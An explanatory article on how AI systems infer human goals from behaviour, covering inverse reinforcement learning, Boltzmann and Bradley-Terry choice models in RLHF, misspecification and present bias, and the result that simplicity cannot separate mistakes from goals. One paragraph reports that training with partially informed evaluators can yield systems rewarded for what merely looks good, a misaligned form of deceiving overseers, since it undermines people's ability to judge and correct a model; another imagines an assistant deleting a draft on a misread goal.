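# When AI assistants infer people's goals using a flawed model of how people choose

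## How does an AI system work out what a person wants from what they do?

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they choose. Economists and psychologists call a version of it revealed preference. It matters for AI because much software now acts on these guesses. For example, social networks pick posts and map apps pick routes using records of what people chose before. Nobody can observe wants directly, so developers have to infer them from behaviour using an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, and that assumption is always partly wrong.

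In an essay on the pitfalls of inferring values from actions, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. The writing is tedious, but the finished paper is worth something to her, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. Each day she can work or relax, and she relaxes until the last possible day. Suppose she also says, sincerely, that the paper matters to her. An assistant watching her could conclude that she doesn't care much about it, or that she cares and keeps putting it off. Her behaviour over the first eight days fits both readings, but she would need opposite kinds of help in each case.

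### Goals, behaviour and the link between them

Researchers usually represent a person's goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for that person. Alice's might assign -1 to a day of writing, 0 to a day of relaxing and some unknown number to the finished paper. Her policy describes what she does, or how likely she is to do each thing, in every situation she could face.

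Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function. The idea dates back at least to 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of it. Ng and Russell gave it its modern form in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

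An assistant can't infer a person's goals from their actions without a decision model, which is an assumption about how the person's reward function produces their choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this a behavioural model, and other papers call it a human model or a planner.

Given a decision model, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule:

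P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each reward function was before anyone watched the person. The middle term is the decision model's estimate of how likely she would be to act as she did if those were her goals. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the updated belief on the left.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the assistant's conclusion depends on its decision model. Suppose the assistant initially thinks Alice is equally likely to care or not care about the paper. Its decision model assumes that a person who cares takes any given day off with probability 0.2, and a person who doesn't care does so with probability 0.8. After one day off, the probability that she doesn't care is 80%. After three days off, it is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If the model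 instead assumes that people who care also procrastinate, and take a day off with probability 0.7, the same prior and the same three days off give a probability of about 60% that she doesn't care.

### Why infer goals at all?

An assistant could learn to copy what a person does without inferring what they want, which is called imitation learning. This is enough for some purposes, but it reproduces the person's mistakes along with their skill, because a record of behaviour doesn't show which actions were mistakes. An assistant that copied Alice exactly would waste eight days and then write the paper in a rush. An assistant that has correctly inferred that she wants the paper finished early can find a better plan than the one she followed.

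Goals also carry over to new situations more easily than habits do. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google used 110 million routes that people had travelled to fit a reward function, which gives each stretch of road a score. An ordinary search algorithm can then find the highest-scoring route to any destination, whereas a system that copied travellers' behaviour would need separate instructions for each destination. Compared with a hand-tuned baseline, the learned scores raised the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the traveller's own by about 16% for driving and 24% for mopeds and other two-wheelers.

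According to the same paper, some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users really prefer, even after considerable effort to filter out poor routes. More generally, inferring a person's goals works better than copying their behavior only when the model of how they choose allows for the mistake they made. An assistant that assumes Alice chose well will find a reward function under which postponing the paper was right. It will then plan accordingly and repeat her mistake, treating it as one of her goals.

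### Three standard decision models

Most IRL work uses one of three decision models. The simplest is optimal choice, which assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest long-run value. Whatever she picked must therefore be at least as good as everything she passed up. The mathematics is clean, but a single mistake can badly distort the inference, because the model can only explain the mistake as something she wanted.

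Boltzmann rationality softens this. People choose better options more often, but not always:

P(option) = exp(beta × value of option) / sum of exp(beta × value) over all options

Beta is the rationality parameter. At beta = 0 the person picks at random, and as beta grows their choices get closer to optimal. For a decision with later consequences, "value" means the total expected reward from taking the action now and acting optimally from then on.

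The formula is common in psychology and economics as well as AI. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers one justification for it. Suppose we know only that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The probability distribution that assumes nothing more is the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin means a lower beta. The paper also applies the formula to behaviour that isn't an explicit choice. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the robot can treat this as a choice of "off" over "let it carry on", just as if the person had compared the two in a questionnaire. But the robot has to guess which options the person was choosing among, and it can guess wrong.

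The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who seeks reward plus a bonus for behaving as randomly as possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of two train routes, a direct one and one with several changes that is slightly faster if you catch every connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but someone who knows that things go wrong may well prefer the direct one. The randomness bonus has roughly this effect because it favours plans that leave room for error.

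*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the forerunner of the causal version, illustrates how maximum entropy differs from Boltzmann rationality with an example of three equally good roads from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a first stretch before they split. A Boltzmann chooser who decides turn by turn is equally likely to go either way at each fork, and so takes the first road 50% of the time and each of the other two 25% of the time. Under maximum entropy, each road has a one-third chance because equally good roads are equally likely.

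Ziebart and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For 53% of the trips held back for testing, their model's predicted route matched at least nine-tenths of the distance driven. The figure was just over 50% for the turn-by-turn model and 43% for simply predicting the fastest route. So the choice of decision model makes a measurable difference, though in this case a modest one. The test concerned routes, not motives, and a model can predict what people do well while being wrong about why they do it.

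### How chatbots came to depend on the Boltzmann formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to shape the behaviour of language models, infers what people want from the choices they make. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the program to maximise it. About an hour of human judgement was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise but would struggle to demonstrate. With language models, people usually compare two written answers to the same prompt.

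The step from answers to rewards uses the Boltzmann formula with only two options, in which case it simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and economists know it as a binary logit. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo scores predicts how often the stronger one wins. Under the plain formula, the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality grows, but people occasionally slip however obvious the answer is. The team therefore adjusted the model by assuming a 10% chance that any response was random.

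The problem is that the training procedure uses the formula as if it were true, although few people take it as a literal account of the mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it as a convenient way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, not as a claim that human values are single numbers.

### What choices can and cannot reveal

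Suppose option A is better for someone than option B by 1 unit of value. With beta at 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that they choose A. With beta at 3, the chance is about 95%. Running the calculation backwards is less satisfying:

| Beta | Difference in value | Beta × difference | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
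| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 95% |

An assistant that sees someone choose A 95% of the time can work out only that beta, which measures how reliably the person chooses what they prefer, times the difference in value between the options is about 3. A careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can produce the same record, and collecting more choices of the same kind won't help the assistant tell them apart.

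If beta is constant, this does little harm, because doubling every value leaves the ranking of options unchanged. But people choose some things more carefully than others. Suppose someone chooses jam carefully (beta 3, value difference 1) and a pension in a hurry (beta 0.5, value difference 4). Beta times the value difference is 3 for the jam and 2 for the pension, so an assistant that assumes the same beta for both will conclude that the jam matters more.

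A worse limitation is that the formula cannot represent a person who regularly picks the worse option, because any positive beta gives the better option more than an even chance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If she accepts nine out of every ten cigarettes she is offered, the formula implies that she values smoking over not smoking by about 2.2 divided by beta. It will predict very well whether she accepts the next cigarette. Lowering beta makes her preference for smoking look noisier or larger, but never reverses it.

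### Two different things called bias

The smoker has what psychologists call a bias, a systematic departure from what would best serve her own goals. The most important bias for Alice is present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches and takes the $100, a regular pattern that random error would not produce.

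People also use the word "bias" for errors in the assistant's model of how a person makes decisions. The technical term for this is misspecification, which means that the process producing the person's choices differs from the one the model assumes. Misspecification is easy to confuse with the person's own biases, but either can occur without the other. An assistant has no special difficulty inferring the goals of a strongly biased person if it models those biases correctly, and it may misread an unbiased person if it expects biases they don't have.

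A decision model can leave out a bias that a person has, as when an assistant takes Alice's procrastination for indifference. It can include a bias that she doesn't have, as when Alice really doesn't care about the paper but an assistant that expects procrastination keeps nagging her to start. It can also include the wrong kind of bias. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may falsely believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want it for its side effects, in which case she has made no mistake. An assistant that settles on the wrong explanation will misjudge what she wants, even if it correctly notices that the choice needs explaining.

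### When the inferred goal is not the person's goal

Such errors produce preference mismatch, a difference between the preferences an assistant attributes to a person and those the person has or would endorse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expressed preferences, which show up in the data, from true preferences, which a cognitive bias may obscure. Standard RLHF typically holds beta fixed and so treats every departure from the true preferences as uniform noise. The paper warns that raters' systematic errors then pass into the reward function, and that the trained model may reproduce or even amplify them. Whether a mismatch exists can depend on how much time and information people get when deciding what they endorse, and philosophers disagree about how much is enough.

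A mismatch that seems small may grow once an assistant acts on it, because of an effect known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The more general form used in AI is that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. The inferred reward function is such a measure. Alice's days off may be decent evidence that she likes a free afternoon, but an assistant that set out to maximise her free afternoons would soon be turning down work she wanted. This can happen in several distinct ways, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the problem matters more as optimisation becomes more powerful, which makes it especially critical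 for AI.

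## How does a wrong model of choice lead to wrong conclusions about goals?

If an assistant's decision model leaves out ignorance, forgetfulness and temptation, the assistant can attribute a person's unexpected behaviour only to random error or to the person's goals. Most false goals arise this way, and the kind of false goal depends on which assumption was wrong.

Assuming the wrong beta does little harm if the true beta is constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this also holds for decisions with later consequences. The errors below are more serious because they can change which options the person seems to prefer.

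### What the person knew

Suppose someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. If an assistant assumes she knew it was closed, it will rule out that she wanted a drink and look for another motive, and it may decide that she wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans give this example and another about a person who keeps forgetting their passwords. An assistant that watches this person's key-presses but has no model of forgetting might infer that they like resetting passwords.

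Choices depend on beliefs as well as goals, and the assistant sees neither. When one of them is known, inferring the other is much easier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes research that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning. That was possible because the researchers could reasonably assume that every player wanted to win. An assistant watching someone walk across town can't make a similar assumption about that person's goal.

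People also don't always know their own tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. A recommender that assumes she already knew this could mistake her experiments for a love of variety. The paper proves that if her choices improve until her average loss per film shrinks to zero, the recommender can find her favourite by guessing that it's whatever she picked last. The total loss from its wrong guesses is hardly more than the loss from her own experiments. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she likes everything else. That requires a stronger assumption, such as that her choices follow the Boltzmann formula while her estimates of her own tastes become accurate.

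The same problem affects the human feedback used to train AI systems. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of what a system did but the training procedure assumes they saw everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, the procedure can infer a goal that leads to the wrong behaviour, because the inferred goal rewards what looks good to evaluators with a partial view.

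### What the person could have done

A person's choice is evidence about her goals only in comparison with the other options she had. If an assistant thinks she turned down an option she never had, it will conclude that she disliked that option.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

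The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over all the available options. If the list has only one option, the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever the shopper's tastes are, so the purchase provides no evidence about them. Adding the second pack to the list makes the same purchase evidence of the shopper's tastes.

Freedman and colleagues tested how much harm a wrong list does by simulating people demonstrating routes across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. The robot had to infer how the person felt about lava and about each extra step. The researchers varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot thought she could choose from. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot then performed than it would have with the correct list. Negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

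| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot assumed she could choose from | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of her real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All her real options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of her real options, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All her real options, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of her real options, plus others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because a few cases had very high regret, up to 24.7.

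In one example, a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. A robot inferring her goals has a list of her options that includes this route but omits the worse one and adds several that are shorter and cross less lava. Her route is the longest on that list and has the most lava, so the robot concludes that she wants long walks through lava, which is the opposite of the truth. More data of the same kind would only make the robot more confident in this conclusion.

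The paper also proves that a wrong list does no harm on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either list, and swapping the robot's list with the person's must give a pair that is just as likely to occur. Each harmful error is then offset by an equally likely helpful one. I doubt real errors are this symmetrical, since people regularly overlook options that a computer can list, while computers rarely overlook options in the same way.

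A more realistic test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests an ending to most people. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This small misunderstanding gave a regret of 0.666. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest giving robots long lists of options, which makes the worst case in the table less likely. That wouldn't help the peanut shopper, because the robot's mistake was to list a pack she hadn't seen.

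### How far ahead the person plans

A chess beginner who wants to win but looks only two moves ahead takes a pawn and loses her queen four moves later. An observer who assumes that she foresaw the loss has to conclude that she wanted the pawn more than the queen, or that she made a random slip.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas write in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that standard models imitate imperfect planning by adding the same amount of noise to optimal decisions in every situation. But a beginner's errors at a game like chess have a pattern. She'll usually spot a threat one move away and miss one four moves away. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) instead describes people as planning several steps ahead, carrying out that part of the plan and then planning again. An observer with this model can infer from a failed plan what someone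 was trying to do. The paper notes that even 18-month-old infants seem to do this, since they offer help to adults who make mistakes.

An assistant can also make the opposite error and assume that people look less far ahead than they do. It will then mistake a step towards a goal for the goal itself. For example, someone may write every evening because they want to finish a paper, but the assistant may conclude that they enjoy writing drafts. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) points out that such an AI system might delete a half-written paper so that its author could enjoy writing it again.

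The available data make this error more likely. As Steinhardt and Evans observe, internet companies have many short records of different people and far fewer long records of one person. Even the long records have gaps. A log may record that a student read course notes online most days, but not the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result.

### How the person weighs the present against the future

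Alice put off writing her paper until the last of nine days because of present bias, not false beliefs or missing options. Researchers often model present bias with hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A reward tomorrow is worth half as much as the same reward today, while a reward in 31 days is worth almost as much as one in 30.

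Suppose writing costs Alice 1 unit of effort and the finished paper brings her 2.5 units a day later. (The 2.5 is invented, and I'm ignoring the tiny penalty for finishing late.) Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Writing tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she waits. The next day she faces the same choice and waits again. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper. She has put it off for eight days even though she cares about it two and a half times as much as she dislikes the work.

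Steinhardt and Evans tested two inference models on this problem. Both were given a value of −1 for the work and estimated the value of the finished paper. The "Optimal" model assumed that Alice plans well apart from some unknown amount of random noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength.

After Alice had waited six days without writing the paper, the Optimal model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it, meaning that finishing it was worth less to her than the effort required. The model assumes that Alice plans well, and a good planner who cared about the paper would have written it on the first day, because waiting only delays its completion. The Possibly Discounting model never assigned a high probability to her not caring, because discounting could also explain the delay.

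Then Alice wrote the paper on the last possible day, but the Optimal model's estimate only returned to roughly where it had been before the first day. A good planner would not wait eight days and then do the work, so the model could fit the whole record only by treating her as very erratic. Nearly random choices give almost no evidence of what someone wants, so the model was left with its prior, even though Alice had completed a task she cared about. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the two models would be wider with a longer deadline.

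Present bias can also lead an observer to infer a desire the person doesn't have. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefit afterwards 30. With the same discounting formula, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so she joins. Once she's a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer who assumes she plans consistently sees her buy a membership and leave, and can explain this only by concluding that she likes buying memberships.

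Exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay, is the only kind of discounting that never produces such reversals. Most IRL research assumes it, though Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

### Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a program that considers several of these explanations at once. Its input is the route someone takes through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The options are a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each gives one payoff on arrival and another a moment later, so a donut can be tempting at first and regretted afterwards.

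The program distinguishes two kinds of people with present bias. A naive planner assumes she'll feel the same way later as she does now. She sets out for the vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. A sophisticated planner predicts that she would go in, so she takes a longer route to avoid the store.

The program isn't given the person's type in advance. It takes many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, type of planner, strength of discounting and amount of noise, and calculates how probable each combination is given the route. On the naive walk, for example, if she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. So she is either very erratic or naive. If she's naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the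 donuts. If she takes the longer route and the noodle shop is closed, the program also includes the possibility that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

In one case, a program that allowed for present bias was given three trips by the same person. She ate at the donut store twice and reached the vegetarian cafe once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. The detour supports this inference because someone who prefers donuts has no reason to walk further to avoid them. A model without present bias inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The 0.59 probability favours the cafe only modestly, but it rises if the program assigns a lower initial probability to very erratic behaviour.

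Evans and colleagues then asked whether people draw similar conclusions, in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated walk, after two earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the vegetarian cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for the naive walk, and avoiding temptation got the highest for the sophisticated one.
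- In the second, people had no earlier trips to go on and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the sophisticated one. They mostly mentioned things the program could represent, and agreed with it about which three kinds of explanation were likeliest. Both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation.
- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips described above. 54% inferred a preference for the vegetarian cafe, give or take 7 percentage points, compared with the program's 59%.

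The last result is close to an even split, so it's weak evidence of a preference for the cafe. It does count against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the favourite, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts. The experiments also measure agreement with human guesses about an invented character, who has no real preferences to check those guesses against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

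### Whether the person was trying to teach

People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call someone who just does the task "literal" and someone who picks actions for what they teach "pedagogic". In their example, a robot may walk on the pavement and has to learn from a person whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person would always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

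Now the robot sees someone use the pavement. If it starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and assumes that she's literal, it should raise the chance to two in three. If it assumes that she's teaching, it should be certain. So a robot that mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson will conclude that walking on grass is forbidden, even if it's allowed. A robot that mistakes a lesson for an ordinary walk will only be less sure than it could be.

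Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff. A robot that assumes people are literal does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher has adapted her behaviour to help it. With a literal person, that robot does at least as well as one that assumes people are teaching, because its assumption is correct. Treating a teacher as literal is therefore never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

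They checked this against data from 60 people who had moved through grids with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or lost them points. Participants in the literal condition earned points only for their own moves, while those in the teaching condition also earned whatever points a learner scored after watching them. As the proof predicts, mistaking literal people for teachers was worse than the reverse. The robot that assumed people were literal did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

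The robot that expected teaching did worse with real people partly because people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of people in the teaching condition better than the simpler model did. But when the researchers simulated that mixture, the robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which would still have left it ahead. Real people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, and those departures caused fewer errors for the robot that used the simpler model.

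### Why good predictions don't guarantee correct goals

Choosing the decision model that best predicts someone's behaviour can still lead to the wrong conclusion about her goals, as Steinhardt and Evans explain. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but if it gets just two days wrong, perhaps because she takes an unexpected break, it will score 98 and lose to the model with the wrong goal.

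They consider an objection to their own argument: real behaviour is richer than a list of days, so a model that captures the person's goal should predict the details better. For example, someone studying for an exam concentrates on what is likely to come up, while someone studying for fun probably doesn't. They reply that researchers have had similar expectations before and been wrong. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built around such trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. This is only an analogy, so it shows that the better explanation can predict less well, but not how often this would happen with human goals.

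A model can fit a person's choices perfectly and still lead to wrong conclusions about their goals. Rawat and Rust describe a common method in economics that assumes the value of one option in each situation and calculates the rest from it. If the assumed value is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, though the model still matches every observed choice probability. They also mention a trivial way to fit any behaviour perfectly, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. With those rewards, planning ahead makes no difference, so each boring day counts as something she wanted for its own sake.

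Milli and Dragan prove a related point with a tiny example. Three people want A and six want B, and each does one of three things:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly assumes that people who want B take the second action twice as often as the third. The first model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does, yet the second infers people's goals more accurately. Both models assume that A and B are equally common, when B is really twice as common. This error matters only for the second action, since the other two reveal the person's goal. For the second action, the first model gives even odds. The second gives odds of two to one in favour of B, which is correct, because its two errors cancel out. So improving one part of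 a decision model can make its conclusions about goals worse if another part is still wrong.

Changing the circumstances can show that some inferred goals are wrong. If a shortcut to the day-100 achievement appears, the theory that she enjoys boring work predicts that she'll ignore it, but she'll probably take it. This doesn't always work, though. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he's in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of circumstances but may still be false. People who judge it false draw on what they know about addiction. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that behaviour alone generally can't reveal both a person's goals and the way they choose.

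## Can behaviour alone show which choices were mistakes?

Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour may not be enough for an assistant to tell her mistakes from her goals. Christiano, one of the researchers who taught the simulated robot to do a backflip, imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The assistant has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem", because real assistants have far less to go on, and considers it wide open.

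Alice's table would list the days she'd put off writing under every possible deadline, and everything she'd say about it, without marking any entry as a mistake. An assistant that followed the table would repeat all her mistakes, so to do better it has to depart from the table somewhere. It can't work out which parts of her behaviour to discard without a model of her mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

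The assistant can't learn a model of the person's errors by keeping whichever version predicts best, because the table of her choices already predicts perfectly and any number of error models are consistent with it. This hardly matters in narrow tasks. Someone driving across town mostly wants to arrive, and a little random noise accounts for most of her errors. Christiano doubts that such a simple approach could work for designing a city or running a company. Cognitive science might not help either, because it might show that there is no definite answer to which choices were mistakes. If the human brain is optimising anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by their goals.

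### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this worry as a theorem. They split a person into her reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of her skill and biases. Her policy is then π = p(R). The assistant knows π completely, as in Christiano's thought experiment, and tries to infer p and R from it.

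Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, because for any policy π there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Alice's behaviour fits a woman who values her paper and procrastinates, but it also fits a woman who cares only about collecting stamps and whose planner turns that wish into eight days of relaxing and one of writing. Although the second account is absurd, no observation of Alice could contradict it, because both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation.

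Bayes' rule can't show from behaviour alone which choices were mistakes, because it has to start from a model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further premise.

A milder ambiguity arises even when the decision model is correct. Imagine paying Alice a bonus each time she enters a room and charging her for it when she leaves. If the amounts allow for her discounting, everything cancels out over time except a constant that depends on where she started, so her best plan stays the same. Rawat and Rust write the adjusted reward as

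new reward = old reward + discount factor × expected h(next situation) − h(current situation)

where h can be any function of the situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, for one standard decision model, behaviour fixes the reward function only up to adjustments of this kind, however rich the data.

An assistant that plans in the same surroundings does no worse if it picks the wrong member of this family, and watching people in enough different surroundings can narrow the choice. The ambiguity between planners and rewards is more serious, because an assistant that picks the wrong pair can do the opposite of what the person wants. Observing more varied behaviour doesn't resolve this ambiguity, since the one-line proof applies to any record of behaviour.

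In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even if the data are unlimited and people choose perfectly rationally.

### How bad a wrong guess could be

Armstrong and Mindermann show that if any reward function could be the true one, an assistant has no cautious plan that does tolerably well under all of them. They use a result that Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals. Whatever plan the assistant picks, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

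Among the possible reward functions, one has the biggest gap between its best and worst plans, and the assistant's plan falls somewhere in that gap. The assistant loses the distance from its plan to the top if this reward function is the true one, and the distance to the bottom if the true one is its exact opposite. The two losses add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more. For example, an assistant might be able to reserve up to ten hours of Alice's week for writing, without knowing whether she wants as many hours as possible or as few as possible. If it reserves five, it is five hours away from what she wants in either case, and any other number is further away in one of them.

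This is a worst case. It doesn't imply that inferred goals are usually so wrong, only that behaviour by itself can't rule it out.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, seems to dispose of the stamp collector. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't reliably lead to the sensible account. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and start with three absurd but very simple pairs:

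| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What an assistant serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action scores 0 | She follows her actual policy whatever her goals are | Anything at all |
| To do whatever she in fact does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her |
| To avoid doing whatever she in fact does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she would do |

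No pair that fits Alice's behaviour can be much simpler than her policy, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and another short instruction, such as "score 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise". All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

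Simplicity doesn't reliably rule out the reverse of the sensible account either. Suppose Alice values the paper and plans with present bias. In the reversed account, every reward has the opposite sign, so she wants the paper not to exist, but her planner flips the signs back before planning with the same present bias. The two flips cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same. Flipping signs takes only a short instruction, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. An assistant that accepted it would try to stop her from finishing the paper.

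Some obvious fixes fail. Requiring a simple reward function leaves the first pair, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring a simple planner leaves the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three, but it allows hybrids that use the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also try counting a program's running time along with its length. This doesn't rule out the first pair, which takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. It doesn't rule out the other two either if the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut.

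In physics, choosing the wrong one of two theories does no harm if they make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay by one of the paper's authors, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Its predictions are the same as general relativity's, so no experiment could tell the two apart. With goals, the choice matters because an assistant will act on it. In an example from a comment under the essay, an assistant might decide that a coffee drinker would really prefer to drink less, and that the coffee is her mistake. It might equally decide that people really want heroin, and that their mistake is not trying it, since they would seek it out once they had tried it. Both theories can match everything people actually do.

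### What is proved and what is conjecture

The one-line theorem and the regret bound don't depend on any measure of simplicity, but the other results depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. A perverse language could represent the sensible account of Alice by the single symbol 0 and need millions of symbols for every alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which steps like flipping the signs add at most some small amount, c, to a program's length. They then prove that the three absurd pairs are within c of the simplest pair that fits, and that the reversed account is within c of the sensible one. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open question.

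The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so a gap of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the conference that published the paper, asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in an earlier draft. The reviewer expected the claim about simplicity to hold up and considered it the paper's main contribution.

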